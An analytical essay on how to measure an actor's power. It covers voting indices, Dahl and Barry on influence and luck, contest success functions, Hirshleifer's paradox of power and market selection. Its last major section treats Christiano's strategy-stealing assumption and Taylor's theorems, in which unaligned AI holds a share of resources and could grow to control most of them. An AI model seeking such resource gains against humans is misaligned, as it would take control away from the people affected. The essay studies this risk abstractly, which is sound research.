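# Measuring an actor's power to shape outcomes: resources, cost-efficiency and flexible influence

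## What a measure of power has to do

A measure of power estimates how far each party can shape the outcome of a vote, a war or a negotiation before it is over. Political scientists, economists and game theorists have proposed many such measures, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently added their own. The measures can differ widely even in a small case. For example, three shareholders might hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company's votes, with more than half the votes needed to pass a proposal. Any two of them can pass a proposal together, but none can do so alone. The Mathematics Democracy Institute uses the same numbers for a parliament of three parties and concludes that the party with 2 percent of the votes has as much influence as each of the others.

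A short count shows why. From the point of view of any one shareholder, the other two can line up in four ways: both for, both against, or split in one direction or the other. When they agree, the third vote changes nothing. When they split, it settles the matter. That makes two cases in four for the smallest holder and two in four for each of the largest. By holdings, a large shareholder has 24.5 times as much as the small one; by cases decided, the three are equal. (Voting indices extend this kind of count to larger bodies.)

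An actor can also have a seat and a vote but no influence. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* describes a county legislature in which five cities cast 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 votes, and 10 votes carry a motion. No combination of the four larger cities adds up to exactly 9, so the smallest city's single vote can never turn a losing total into a winning one.

In real companies, the size of a shareholder's stake also differs from its power to decide votes. In *Shareholder Voting Power*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Georgetown law professor Jonathon Zytnick describes calculating the share of possible coalitions in which the largest shareholder of a US public company would decide the vote. The size of the largest stake explained only about half of the differences between firms. Adding the concentration of the other large holdings raised this to 84 percent. Some holders of about 20 percent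 were decisive in over 99 percent of coalitions. Delaware's legislature nevertheless chose a test based on holdings, under which nobody with less than a third of the voting stock counts as controlling a company through that stock alone.

So which quantity, if we can know it beforehand, tells us whose aims will determine the result?

### Resources and influence

An actor is a person, group, state, firm or AI system that has aims and chooses among actions. Its resources are what it holds and can spend, such as money, computing capacity, land, soldiers and votes. Its cost-efficiency is the result it gets per unit of resource spent, so a campaign that wins 100 voters for $1,000 is twice as cost-efficient as one that wins 50 for the same money. Its influence is the difference its choices make to what happens.

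People often treat resources and influence as the same thing, and David Baldwin (1971), in *Money and Power*, blamed this habit for a good deal of confusion in political science. His test case was money, which suits the resource view about as well as any case could, since it buys nearly anything from nearly anyone. He argued that money is still neither necessary nor sufficient for getting someone to sell. A buyer with an honest face, an acquaintance behind the counter or something to barter may manage without it, and an American quarter buys nothing from a French vending machine. Money makes a purchase very probable over a wide range of goods and sellers, so it is a useful predictor, but the purchase itself is a relation between two people, not something either of them possesses.

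### Power as a difference in probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, put a number on that relation. His starting point was a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, and nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done it anyway. A policeman who turns traffic left at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power over the drivers. Dahl therefore subtracted what would have happened anyway. If A is the actor, B the person A wants to move and x the thing B might do, the amount of A's power is

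M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act).

In Dahl's worked example, a student named Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is 0.3. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the request reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

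In the Jones example, M rises from 0 to 0.98 even though the professor and the student stay the same, so M depends on how the actor acts and which response is being measured. Dahl distinguished these from what he called the base of power, meaning everything an actor could exploit to influence someone else, such as a President's patronage or veto. The base is inert until the actor uses it. Resources in the sense above are bases, so a list of them gives no value of M without a further claim about how well the actor will use them and on whom.

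Dahl's definition concerns power over another actor, but there is an older dispute about whether to start there. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival conceptions in modern thought, one that reduces all social power to power over others and one that treats the power to bring about outcomes as basic. *Conversation analysis and power* reports that the theorist Pansardi tried to dissolve the dispute by arguing that "power over" and "power to" refer to the same social facts, because getting an outcome in society involves changing somebody's incentives.

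That seems right for most bargaining but wrong in some cases. Baldwin's man who picks apples from a tree gets them without influencing anyone. The 2 percent shareholder can get a proposal passed whenever the two large holders split, without changing either one's mind. Someone who wants to forecast results needs to measure an actor's power to bring them about. Power over others matters because it is one way to bring about results, often the main one.

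### Power and luck

An actor may get what it wants without having made any difference. The political philosopher Brian Barry defined terms for this in a 1980 article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is the probability that an actor gets what it wants without trying, and decisiveness is the increase in that probability if it does try. The actor's chance of success is the sum of the two.

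Suppose a trade association has a 0.90 probability of getting its tariff if it does nothing and 0.95 if it lobbies, while a charity can raise the probability that its bill passes from 0.10 to 0.50 by campaigning. An actor's decisiveness is the difference its action makes to the probability of the outcome, which is Dahl's M with the outcome in place of B's response. If both act, the association is nearly twice as likely to succeed, but the charity is eight times as decisive, because its campaign adds 0.40 to the probability of success and the association's lobbying adds 0.05.

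For Barry, power meant more than being decisive on one occasion. By his definition, an actor is more powerful the more opposition it can overcome, meaning the wider the range of unfavourable preferences among the others within which it can still decide the result. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will see more outcomes it likes, but that makes it luckier than Costa Rica without making it more powerful.

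The three shareholders show how much capacity and success can differ. Suppose the two large holders want the same thing nine times in ten, while the small holder is equally likely to want either outcome, regardless of what they want. The small holder now decides one vote in ten, because the others rarely split. Each large holder still decides half of the votes, since the other two disagree half the time. A large holder ends up on the winning side 95 percent of the time and the small one 55 percent. Nobody's capacity has changed, because each shareholder is still decisive in two of the same four alignments, and only the frequency of those alignments is different.

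In practice, this sometimes matters little. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) found that traditional indices of voting power, which measure capacity in yes-or-no votes, approximate actual success well in committees whose members have unequal votes.

A harder dispute is whether lasting luck counts as power. Keith Dowding, who took up Barry's distinction, argued that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that the way a society works gives them what they want without their having to act. His example was the owners of capital, whom elected governments seldom oppose because elections and short time horizons constrain politicians. Lukes and Haglund reject the label. They argue that investors constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, and that a match between interests and outcomes that persists for decades is not luck. They add that political choices have given capital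 a different amount of power in Scandinavia than elsewhere.

If influence is the difference an actor's choices make, then part of this objection succeeds. Ministers who drop a bill because investors would move their money have responded to something investors can do, even if no investor acted. Calling this luck because the investors got their way "without trying" looks like a mistake. But Dowding also offered a way to tell power from luck, which is to challenge the group's interests and see whether it can respond. If ministers would have dropped the bill even with investors unable to move their money, the investors were lucky. Powerful actors and systematically lucky ones look the same until other people's wishes change, so Barry thought that power matters more to an actor the less sure it is which side others will take.

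### Four tests

A measure that is to answer the question about the shareholders, or about states, firms and AI systems, has to do four things.

A measure of power has to be computable before the outcome. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl recognized that a senator who guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way, would rank at the very top under this method while influencing nobody. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The ranking put Senators George and Hoey in the highest group on both foreign policy and taxes. The method would have produced the same result if Hoey merely followed George, though Dahl had no evidence that he did.

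A measure of power has to compare unlike actors. Dahl could get each of ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power until someone decided that the two sets of responses were comparable, and that this decision should depend on the purpose of each study. Money is appealing as a yardstick largely because a common unit seems to remove this problem.

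A measure of power has to account for what other actors do. Zytnick points out that a 22 percent stake may give its holder far more power when the other holders are small and scattered than a 35 percent stake would against several large, cohesive holders. Dahl's M reflects other people's behaviour only as it is at the time, so if a new opponent appears, both of the probabilities it compares change. Barry and Dowding tried to fix this by asking how an actor would fare if the others wanted different things.

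A measure of power also has to predict who prevails. This requirement is in tension with the repair just described, because a pure measure of capacity deliberately leaves out luck, and luck helps to settle who gets their way, as it did for the two large shareholders with their 95 percent. The fairest tests are contests in which the two sides' aims conflict, such as a war or a fight over a bill, because agreement between them cannot then be mistaken for influence. Even in these contests, powerful friends can make the result harder to interpret.

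Dahl's own definition does badly on the first test and worse on the second, as he more or less admitted. He defended it as a standard for judging the cruder measures that researchers can compute. Those measures fall into four families. The first adds up the resources each actor owns, and the better versions adjust for how efficiently the actor turns them into results. The second measures flexible influence, a concept from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is influence over the future that an actor can decide later how to use. The third measures the range of goals an actor could reach from its current position. The fourth measures leverage, which is how much everyone else needs the actor's vote, consent or restraint.

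## Resources and cost-efficiency as the measure

An observer can count resources before a contest begins. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, report that the United States spent $916 billion on its military in 2023 and the world as a whole over $2 trillion. Anyone can use such figures to calculate a ratio between two rivals without knowing what either plans to do. Official budgets leave out some intelligence spending, the long-term care of veterans and civilian research that is military in practice, but an analyst can add them. Dahl had no comparable way to correct his ranking of senators, because he could not tell who had followed whom.

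Money also buys most other means of influence, and as Baldwin pointed out, it does so faster than other resources. A company with cash can hire lawyers for a lawsuit this year and lobbyists for a bill next year, so a forecaster who knows how much cash it has does not have to guess which it will need. Wealth can also grow, and slightly faster growth leads to much greater wealth if it lasts.

An analyst adjusts for cost-efficiency by multiplying each side's resources by its cost-efficiency. For example, if a campaign with $40 million spends half as much to win each voter as a rival with $80 million, the two count as equal.

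### From effort to a chance of winning

An inventory gives a ratio, such as 60 to 40, but a forecaster needs a probability. Economists get from one to the other with a contest success function, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how firms and lobbies compete for government favours. If C₁ to Cₙ are the efforts of n contestants, the chance that contestant i wins is

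pᵢ = Cᵢ^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m + … + Cₙ^m).

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) notes that p, the probability of winning, can also stand for a share of the prize if the prize is divisible. The exponent m determines how much a lead in effort raises a side's chance of winning. If one side puts in 60 and the other 40, the stronger side wins 60 percent of the time at m = 1. Its chance rises to 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69 percent, at m = 2 and to 88 percent at m = 5.

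We can think of m as a measure of how little luck matters. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The less the random factors vary, the higher m is. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations, a classic model of combat.

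If the weaker side's costs fall by half, its 40 buys as much effort as 80 would buy for its rival. At m = 1, its chance rises from 40 percent to 80/140, or 57 percent.

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with 60, equal costs | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Side with 40, equal costs | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Side with 40, its costs halved | 57% | 64% | 81% |

The side with 40 matches its rival at any value of m once it is 1.5 times as cost-efficient. If it is more efficient than that, a high m helps it, because the formula magnifies a lead in effort whether the lead came from money or from skill.

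Some advantages do not come from spending. Skaperdas and Vaidya add a weight to the formula for things like better military technology or favourable geography. For lobbying and lawsuits, they add another for the decision-maker's leaning. Suppose one side spends 40 and the other 60, and a regulator starts out 60 percent inclined towards the side that spends less. At m = 1, with nothing else favouring either side, the weighted efforts are 0.6 × 40 and 0.4 × 60, both 24, so the contest is even. The regulator's leaning offsets the other side's 50 percent advantage in spending, but comparing the two sides' accounts would not reveal it.

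Another weakness of the formula is that m is hard to know in practice. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of such functions. In a contest between two sides, the side with more effective effort is the favourite at every m, but its odds depend on m. A forecaster who knows only that the efforts are 60 and 40 could defend giving the stronger side any chance of winning from 60 to 88 percent, or one outside that range.

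With more than two contestants, the formula assumes that the odds between any two of them depend only on their own efforts. This assumption suits contests in which everyone acts alone, but it works badly for the three shareholders who hold 49, 49 and 2 percent. If votes count as effort, the smallest holder has a 2 percent chance at m = 1 and less than a tenth of a percent at m = 2, although it decides the vote in as many alignments as each of the others. Alliances also change the results. If three rivals put in 40, 30 and 30, the two smaller ones have a combined chance of 53 percent at m = 2 when they fight separately and 69 percent when they pool their efforts. The forecaster therefore has to know who will act together before calculating the odds.

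Hirshleifer had a different complaint. Under Tullock's formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything to any opponent who puts in anything at all. Peace can never last in such a model, because if neither side arms, the first to buy a single weapon raises its chance from 50 to 100 percent. He proposed a formula based on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))),

where k does the job that m did before. At k = 0.04, a side with 60 against 40 wins 69 percent of the time, the same as under Tullock's formula at m = 2. If both sides double their efforts to 120 and 80, Tullock's formula still gives 69 percent and Hirshleifer's gives 83. A side that puts in nothing against 100 keeps a chance of about 2 percent, or a 2 percent share of the spoils. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference formula suited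 fights in which the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted.

### Owning and committing

Both formulas take effort as their input, and an actor's effort may be much smaller than its wealth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through the simplest case, in which two actors compete for a prize of fixed value V under Tullock's formula and each pays for its own effort. When both spend C, one more dollar raises a side's chance of winning by m/(4C). Each side keeps spending until that gain, multiplied by V, falls to one dollar, which happens at C = mV/4. For a contract worth $100 million at m = 1, each side spends $25 million. A company with $600 million and a company with $400 million would therefore have an even chance. The richer company's additional $200 million doesn't help it, because spending more than $25 million would cost more than it gained. Wealth affects the outcome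 in this case only when one side cannot afford the $25 million.

How much each side wants the prize can matter more than its wealth. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, which uses the difference formula with k = 0.04, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The keener side commits about 66 units of effort and has a 93 percent chance of winning, while the other side commits nothing. Neither side's wealth enters the calculation, so comparing their treasuries would not have explained the result. The effort each side commits to the contest would be a better measure of resources, but that figure may not be available until the contest is under way.

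### The paradox of power

A poorer side may also commit more of what it has. Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, and argues that this is because they have good reason to fight harder.

In the model behind this argument, each side divides its means between producing goods and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into one pool, and Tullock's formula decides who gets it, or how they share it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if both sides are equally good at producing, and their holdings are not too far apart, each puts the same amount into fighting: m/(m + 1) times the average of their holdings. With holdings of 60 and 40 and m = 1, each side puts 25 into fighting, which is 42 percent of what the richer side has and 62.5 percent of what the poorer side has. The richer side then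 produces 35 and the poorer side 15, so the pool is 50, and each side can expect 25 from it.

The richer side has enough resources to fight harder, but it stops after putting 25 units into fighting. Every unit it moves into fighting comes out of a pool it expects to get half of, and beyond 25, a larger share no longer makes up for the smaller pool. The poorer side faces the same trade-off, so it stops at the same point.

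The poorer side starts with 40 percent of the resources and ends with half of the output. It is still worse off in absolute terms, because it gets 25 and would have produced 40 for itself without any fighting. When the gap is wider, the poorer side can gain in absolute terms too. If the two sides hold 90 and 10 at m = 1, the poorer side does best by putting everything into fighting, and the richer side's best reply is to put in about 22. The poorer side can then expect 32 percent of a pool of about 68, which is roughly 22 and more than twice what it started with. Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form like this one, in which the gap only narrows.

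The paradox disappears if fighting is decisive enough. With the same holdings of 90 and 10 but m = 5, the richer side puts in about 18 and can expect 95 percent of the pool, more than its original 90 percent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the strong form also need not hold if production has diminishing returns.

The same model also shows that cost-efficiency at one task can be a handicap at another. If both sides have equal holdings, one is twice as productive as the other, and m = 1, the more productive side wins only 41 percent of the time. It gives up twice as much output for each unit it moves into fighting, so it arms less. An analyst who adjusts resources for efficiency therefore has to measure efficiency at the activity that decides the contest. For example, a firm that makes its product cheaply may not be able to lobby cheaply.

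Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. They first asked whether people would fight as much as self-interest implies or hold back so that the group earned more. The subjects mostly behaved as the self-interested model predicts, with some drift towards cooperation, especially when they kept the same partner from round to round. The experiments also supported the paradox. Because the subjects had no armies and answered to no voters, the results are evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model, not that wars follow it.

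All of this holds only if each side can take what the other has produced. Where courts and police protect property well, the richer side keeps most of its output however hard the poorer side is willing to fight, and its wealth can build up from year to year.

### How advantages compound

The AI researcher Mark Xu illustrates this in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* with an investor who has $100 and accidentally gives $50 of it to a competing firm. The investor doubles its money every year and the competitor triples its own. After five years the investor has $1,600 and the competitor $12,150, or 88 percent of the total. After ten years the figures are $51,200 and about $2.95 million, and the competitor has 98 percent. (Whether the slower investor could simply copy the faster one is a separate question.)

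Each year multiplies the ratio of the competitor's money to the investor's by 3/2, which is also the ratio of 60 to 40, so five years of growth give the same 88 percent as Tullock's formula at m = 5. Faster growth also overcomes a poor start fairly quickly. If the competitor had begun with 10 percent of the money instead of half, it would have overtaken the investor during the sixth year.

Real differences in growth are usually much smaller than in Xu's example. Someone who earns 7 percent a year needs about 37 years to become twice as rich as someone who started with the same amount and earns 5 percent. Even in Xu's example, the slower investor has over a thousand times its original money after ten years. It is far better able to buy a house at a fixed price, but it will lose if it has to outbid the faster investor for the only house on the island. Relative wealth is the better guide to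 influence when actors bid against each other, as they do for votes, land or a government's attention.

Economists have long debated the market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a version of it for complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event. In such markets, whether a trader survives in the long run or dwindles to nothing depends only on its beliefs and its discount factor, which is the weight it gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Starting wealth makes no difference to who survives, as long as everyone starts with something.

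For example, two equally patient traders start with equal wealth and bet against each other on every toss of a fair coin. Each divides its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it believes in, which is the best plan for someone who cares about proportional gains. One trader correctly thinks heads has a 50 percent chance, and the other thinks it has a 60 percent chance. Heads increases the mistaken trader's wealth relative to its rival's by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, while tails increases the accurate trader's relative wealth by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One head and one tail together increase the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to its rival's by about 4 percent. The accurate trader has 89 percent of their combined wealth after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and 98 percent after 200 tosses with 100 heads.

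Patience works in a similar way. If two traders have the same beliefs and returns, but one consumes 3 percent of its wealth each year and the other 5 percent, the thriftier one holds 89 percent of their combined wealth after a century. A patient trader can therefore survive with somewhat worse judgement than its rivals. The theorem also covers traders who learn. Other things being equal, markets favour traders who update by Bayes' rule from a set of hypotheses that includes the truth and, among these, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate.

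This result suggests that whose aims prevail depends less on what each actor holds today than on how well each uses it. But it applies only under narrow conditions. Blume and Easley also showed that it can fail when markets are incomplete. If nobody sells a claim on the event that a trader understands better than everyone else, the trader cannot profit from understanding it. Attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and even impatient traders with false beliefs may last indefinitely. In a later paper, they found that the conditions for survival in the earlier work were necessary but not sufficient, so a trader could meet them and still vanish. The theorem also describes only the limit as time goes on, and a war or an election will often end long before the limit matters.

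The theorem also assumes that traders keep what they win. Skaperdas and Vaidya complain that economists seldom state this assumption, although enforcing property rights is expensive everywhere. Where enforcement fails, the paradox of power applies, and the trader who has done best in the market has the most for others to take. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the actors' property rights are enforced, which a list of their assets doesn't show.

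### Does power convert like money?

So far the calculations have used a single unit for each side's resources. Baldwin's main objection to treating power like money was that politics has no such unit. He asked his readers to imagine an economy with 500,000 kinds of goods and no money. Each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to price everything in one good, and he thought political scientists who try to measure power had not yet reached such an agreement. They can count soldiers, tanks and votes as easily as economists count pigs and dollars, but they have no accepted rate for exchanging a tank for a vote.

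Political resources are also harder to move from one use to another. A police officer can use a badge to stop a car, but not to set a tax rate. Baldwin suspected that this was a good thing, and suggested that narrow limits on what each office can do help to keep government limited. In a totalitarian state, by contrast, ruling-party membership can get a person their way at home, in shops and on the street. If he was right, resources should predict influence less well in constitutional states than in totalitarian ones, at least across different areas of life.

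He also pointed out that two people can gain power over each other at the same time. When Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each man becomes better able to control the other's movements. A contest formula, in which the chances of winning always add up to one, can describe a fight over the island's only boat, but it cannot represent a gain for both men.

Karl Deutsch, the political scientist Baldwin was criticizing, accepted that nobody can count power exactly, but held that one can estimate it from visible resources, such as the number of supporters, voters or soldiers available in a particular political context. Baldwin replied that people could have estimated purchasing power the same way before money existed, and that they invented money because doing so was such a nuisance.

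Baldwin is right that no single total can rank a general, a billionaire and a party leader for all purposes, but this is less of a problem for Deutsch's estimate, which is tied to a particular context. Both sides in a war bring troops and weapons, and both sides in a lobbying fight bring money and staff, so a forecaster can often compare the same kinds of resources. When the sides bring different resources, the forecaster has to choose an exchange rate and defend it. Political scientists do this when they calculate a capability ratio, one state's share of the combined material capabilities of two states in a dispute, and they can check its predictions against past disputes. Voting indices avoid the problem, but they need a voting rule, which most wars, markets and negotiations lack. For those, resources adjusted for cost-efficiency remain the best countable proxy for influence.

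## Flexible influence: power whose use can be decided later

Resources are easiest to count when everyone knows what the contest is about, such as a bill or a strip of territory. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a contest without such limits, over how the universe's resources are used in the long run. In his starting case, unaligned AI (AI whose aims the people it affects do not share) controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. He asked whether humans could then expect at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to end up serving purposes they like.

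A large lead today is not enough for this, because a small actor that grows faster can end up with nearly everything, as the competing firm did in Xu's example of the two investors. Humans would keep their 99 percent only if they could gain influence as fast as the AI does. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, they could, because for any strategy an unaligned AI has for influencing the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible, in his sense, if the humans can decide later what to do with it.

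The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument in game theory. In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones, the first to get five in a row wins, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method, so both would be sure to win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The argument works even if nobody has ever seen the method. Christiano similarly claims that humans have a strategy available that is as good as the AI's, and that they don't need to spy on the AI to use it.

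### Why flexibility matters

In Christiano's view, humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips can start turning steel into paperclips today. An AI's strategy is therefore worth copying only if humans can decide later how to use what it produces. Making money is one such strategy. As he put it, an aligned AI, one that pursues its users' aims, can copy an unaligned AI's way of earning money exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

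Some strategies use up influence instead of adding to it, and humans don't need to copy those. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of humanity accidentally handing 10 percent of its power to an AI that uses it all to make paperclips. Humanity loses only that 10 percent. Strategies that gain more influence are the dangerous ones, and they are also the most likely to be useful to someone with other aims.

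Flexibility depends on what the holder might later want. In replies to Christiano's post, Wei Dai described an AI that uses up things humans would have valued to get things useful mainly to itself. Humans who copied this strategy might discover their own goals too late. Dai added that this was not a problem for Christiano's plan, in which humans stop relying on such copying, perhaps within a thousand years, before they reach most of the universe's resources. It is still a problem for measuring flexible influence. For example, the owner of an ancient forest can cut it down and sell the timber for cash, which seems to be the most flexible resource, but cash cannot bring the forest back if the owner later decides that old forests are what matter.

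The same action can raise one actor's power and destroy another's. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI might become more powerful if all humans died, while humanity would not. A common scale for flexible influence would therefore have to allow for different aims or specify which aims count.

### Influence as a weight on preferences

Christiano offered a crude picture of how influence determines the long-run outcome. Only some outcomes are achievable, and different groups prefer different ones among these. He expects the groups to eventually approach an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could change to everyone's benefit. Many outcomes are efficient, and which one the groups reach depends on how much influence backs each set of preferences.

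Economists have a standard way to write this down, although Christiano did not use a formula. If Uᵢ(o) is how much group i values outcome o, and wᵢ is the group's weight, then the outcome is the achievable o that maximizes

w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o).

Suppose two groups with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 divide a fixed stock of resources, and each group values doubling its share equally, whatever it starts with. The weighted sum of their utilities is then largest when they get 99 percent and 1 percent of the resources. If each group instead values every additional unit equally, the sum is largest when the heavier group gets everything. So a group's weight equals its share of the resources only under particular preferences. This model also doesn't explain where the weights come from. Christiano's answer was that preferences today get much of their weight from the resources and other influence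 of the people who hold them.

He also argued that our choices hardly change which outcomes are achievable, because that depends mostly on distant stars, which we can't yet affect. Colonizing space sooner would bring more stars within reach, but our decisions might move the date only by decades, which is very little compared with the billions of years that astronomical events take. Apart from causing extinction, then, we mostly affect the long run by changing the weights.

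The expectation of efficiency is the weakest step in this argument. Dai replied that it amounts to assuming coordination is easy, at least in the long run, and that coordination across cosmic distances could be hard. Christiano had already conceded that the expectation was not obvious, especially because bargaining can fail. If groups waste much of what they are competing for, we can no longer infer the outcome from the weights.

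### Why a majority can copy a minority

Many strategies help an actor by helping people who are similar to it. Christiano gives the example of preferring to work with people who share one's values. Someone else can copy this successfully only if their own values are at least as common. He concluded that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way round.

In a hypothetical town of 100 merchants, 90 share one faith and 10 share another. If the 90 decide to trade only with each other, each has 89 trading partners. The 10 can adopt the same rule, but each would then have only 9. The 90, however, can copy whatever the 10 do. If trading in closed circles of ten worked best, for example, the 90 could form nine of them.

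Some strategies are harder to copy, even for a majority. Christiano mentions a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might help one set of values and have no equivalent for any other. The majority might still be able to set up a different parliament, but he is unsure whether that would be enough.

### Taylor's theorem

For the 99 percent case, Christiano relied on an argument by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, who proved a version of it for unit-sum games. A unit-sum game is one in which the players' shares of a prize always add up to one. Each of n players chooses an action from the same list. There may also be some unknown fact x that affects the result, such as where the gold is in a race between prospectors. Once everyone has chosen, player i receives

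sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) ≥ 0, where s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric if it makes no difference who the players are, so when two players swap actions, they also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing those actions.

Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric game, where k is a whole number greater than 1. For every possible x, and whatever policy the other players follow, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. The proof treats the m players outside the coalition as one rival.

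1. The rival has at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition has at least k − 1 times as many as the rival. It can therefore form k − 1 groups of m players each. Any players left over can do whatever they like.
2. Each group chooses its actions by following the rival's policy. If the policy is random, each group makes its own independent draw.
3. There are now k groups of the same size following the same policy, counting the rival. Exchanging any one of them with the rival would leave all the probabilities as they were. By symmetry, each group must have the same expected share, which we can call e.
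4. The expected shares of these k groups cannot add up to more than one, so e is at most 1/k. The coalition gets everything that the rival does not get, which is at least 1 − 1/k, or (k − 1)/k.

The coalition doesn't need to know x. If x makes an action unexpectedly profitable, the groups that copied the rival take that action as often as the rival does, so they profit from it equally.

With 100 players, the guarantee depends on how many times the rival fits into the coalition:

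| Coalition | Rival | Groups the size of the rival | Players left over | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 10 | two thirds |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | half |

Christiano's example works out evenly because 99 is an exact multiple of 1. A coalition of 60 players can form only one group as large as its 40-player rival, and the other 20 players add nothing to the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee also rises in jumps. A coalition of 66 is guaranteed only half, because it can form only one group as large as its 34-player rival, but a coalition of 67 can form two groups of 33 and is guaranteed two thirds.

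A better proof would not remove these gaps, because in some games the coalition can't do better. Suppose each of 100 players picks one of 40 colours, and those who picked the least popular colour (or colours, if there is a tie) share the prize equally. The rival's 40 members each pick a different colour. With 100 players spread over 40 colours, the least popular colour has at most two players, one of whom belongs to the rival. The coalition of 60 therefore has at most one winner for each of the rival's, so it gets at most half the prize, even if it sees the rival's choices first. With 30 colours, the same reasoning limits a coalition of 70 to two thirds of the prize.

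In this game, 40 percent of the players can take half of the prize, so Taylor's theorem does not prove in general that influence stays proportional to resources. Proportionality is guaranteed only when the coalition's size is an exact multiple of its rival's, as with 99 against 1.

### What a minority cannot do

In other games a majority gets far more than its proportional share. Taylor's Theorem 1 states that, for any number of players, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any majority can get an expected share as close to 100 percent as one likes.

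Her proof uses a guessing game in which 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A coalition of 51 secretly draws a number at random, and all its members name it. The other 49 can only guess, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right number, and together they can expect less than a tenth of 1 percent of the prize. Their expected share shrinks as the list of numbers gets longer.

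Even if the 49 know the coalition's method perfectly and copy it, by drawing a number of their own and all naming it, they will almost always end up with the second most popular number, because the method only works for a majority. A coalition just short of half the players therefore can't count on any fixed share across all such games.

The majority's success in this game depends on secrecy. If the number leaked, all 49 people in the minority could name it and take 49 percent of the prize. Theorem 2 is less demanding, since the coalition only has to coordinate within groups the size of the rival, and each group needs no more coordination or secrecy than the rival has. Taylor thought this mattered because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it.

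### The conditions behind the guarantee

The proof of Theorem 2 relies mainly on symmetry. Equal groups must have equal opportunities, so the proof fails if the rival owns the only good harbour or has a talent that nobody else can acquire. All the groups on the majority's side must also play the copied policy. The two shareholders with 49 percent each would be safe as a single coalition with 98 percent of the votes, but the theorem doesn't apply to either of them acting separately, because each is then in the minority.

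Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the post in its comments, thought that humans with 99 percent of resources would probably keep them if they had solved the alignment problem and were not fighting each other. He was less sure how the world would get into that position. He worried about scenarios in which people deploy unaligned AI systems without having solved alignment. In those scenarios, he expected the AI systems to end up with most of the resources, after which Taylor's theorem offers humans no protection.

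The prize must also have a fixed total. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in his comments on Christiano's post that real contests do not meet this condition. He observed, for instance, that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods but benefit from them just as much. Copying can still keep the groups level when the total varies, but their shares may then be worth less. If half the prize is lost when everyone follows the rival's policy, 99 groups that copy it end up with 99 percent of what remains, or 49.5 percent of the original prize.

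Finally, the proof assumes that the coalition knows the rival's policy. In practice it may not, and even a known policy may not transfer directly. "Build a port at the mouth of the river" is good advice only for an actor who owns the river mouth. Taylor acknowledged this and suggested treating each action in her game as a rule for turning one's own circumstances into a strategy, such as "find the best site you own and build there". She did not know how to extract such a rule from watching another actor.

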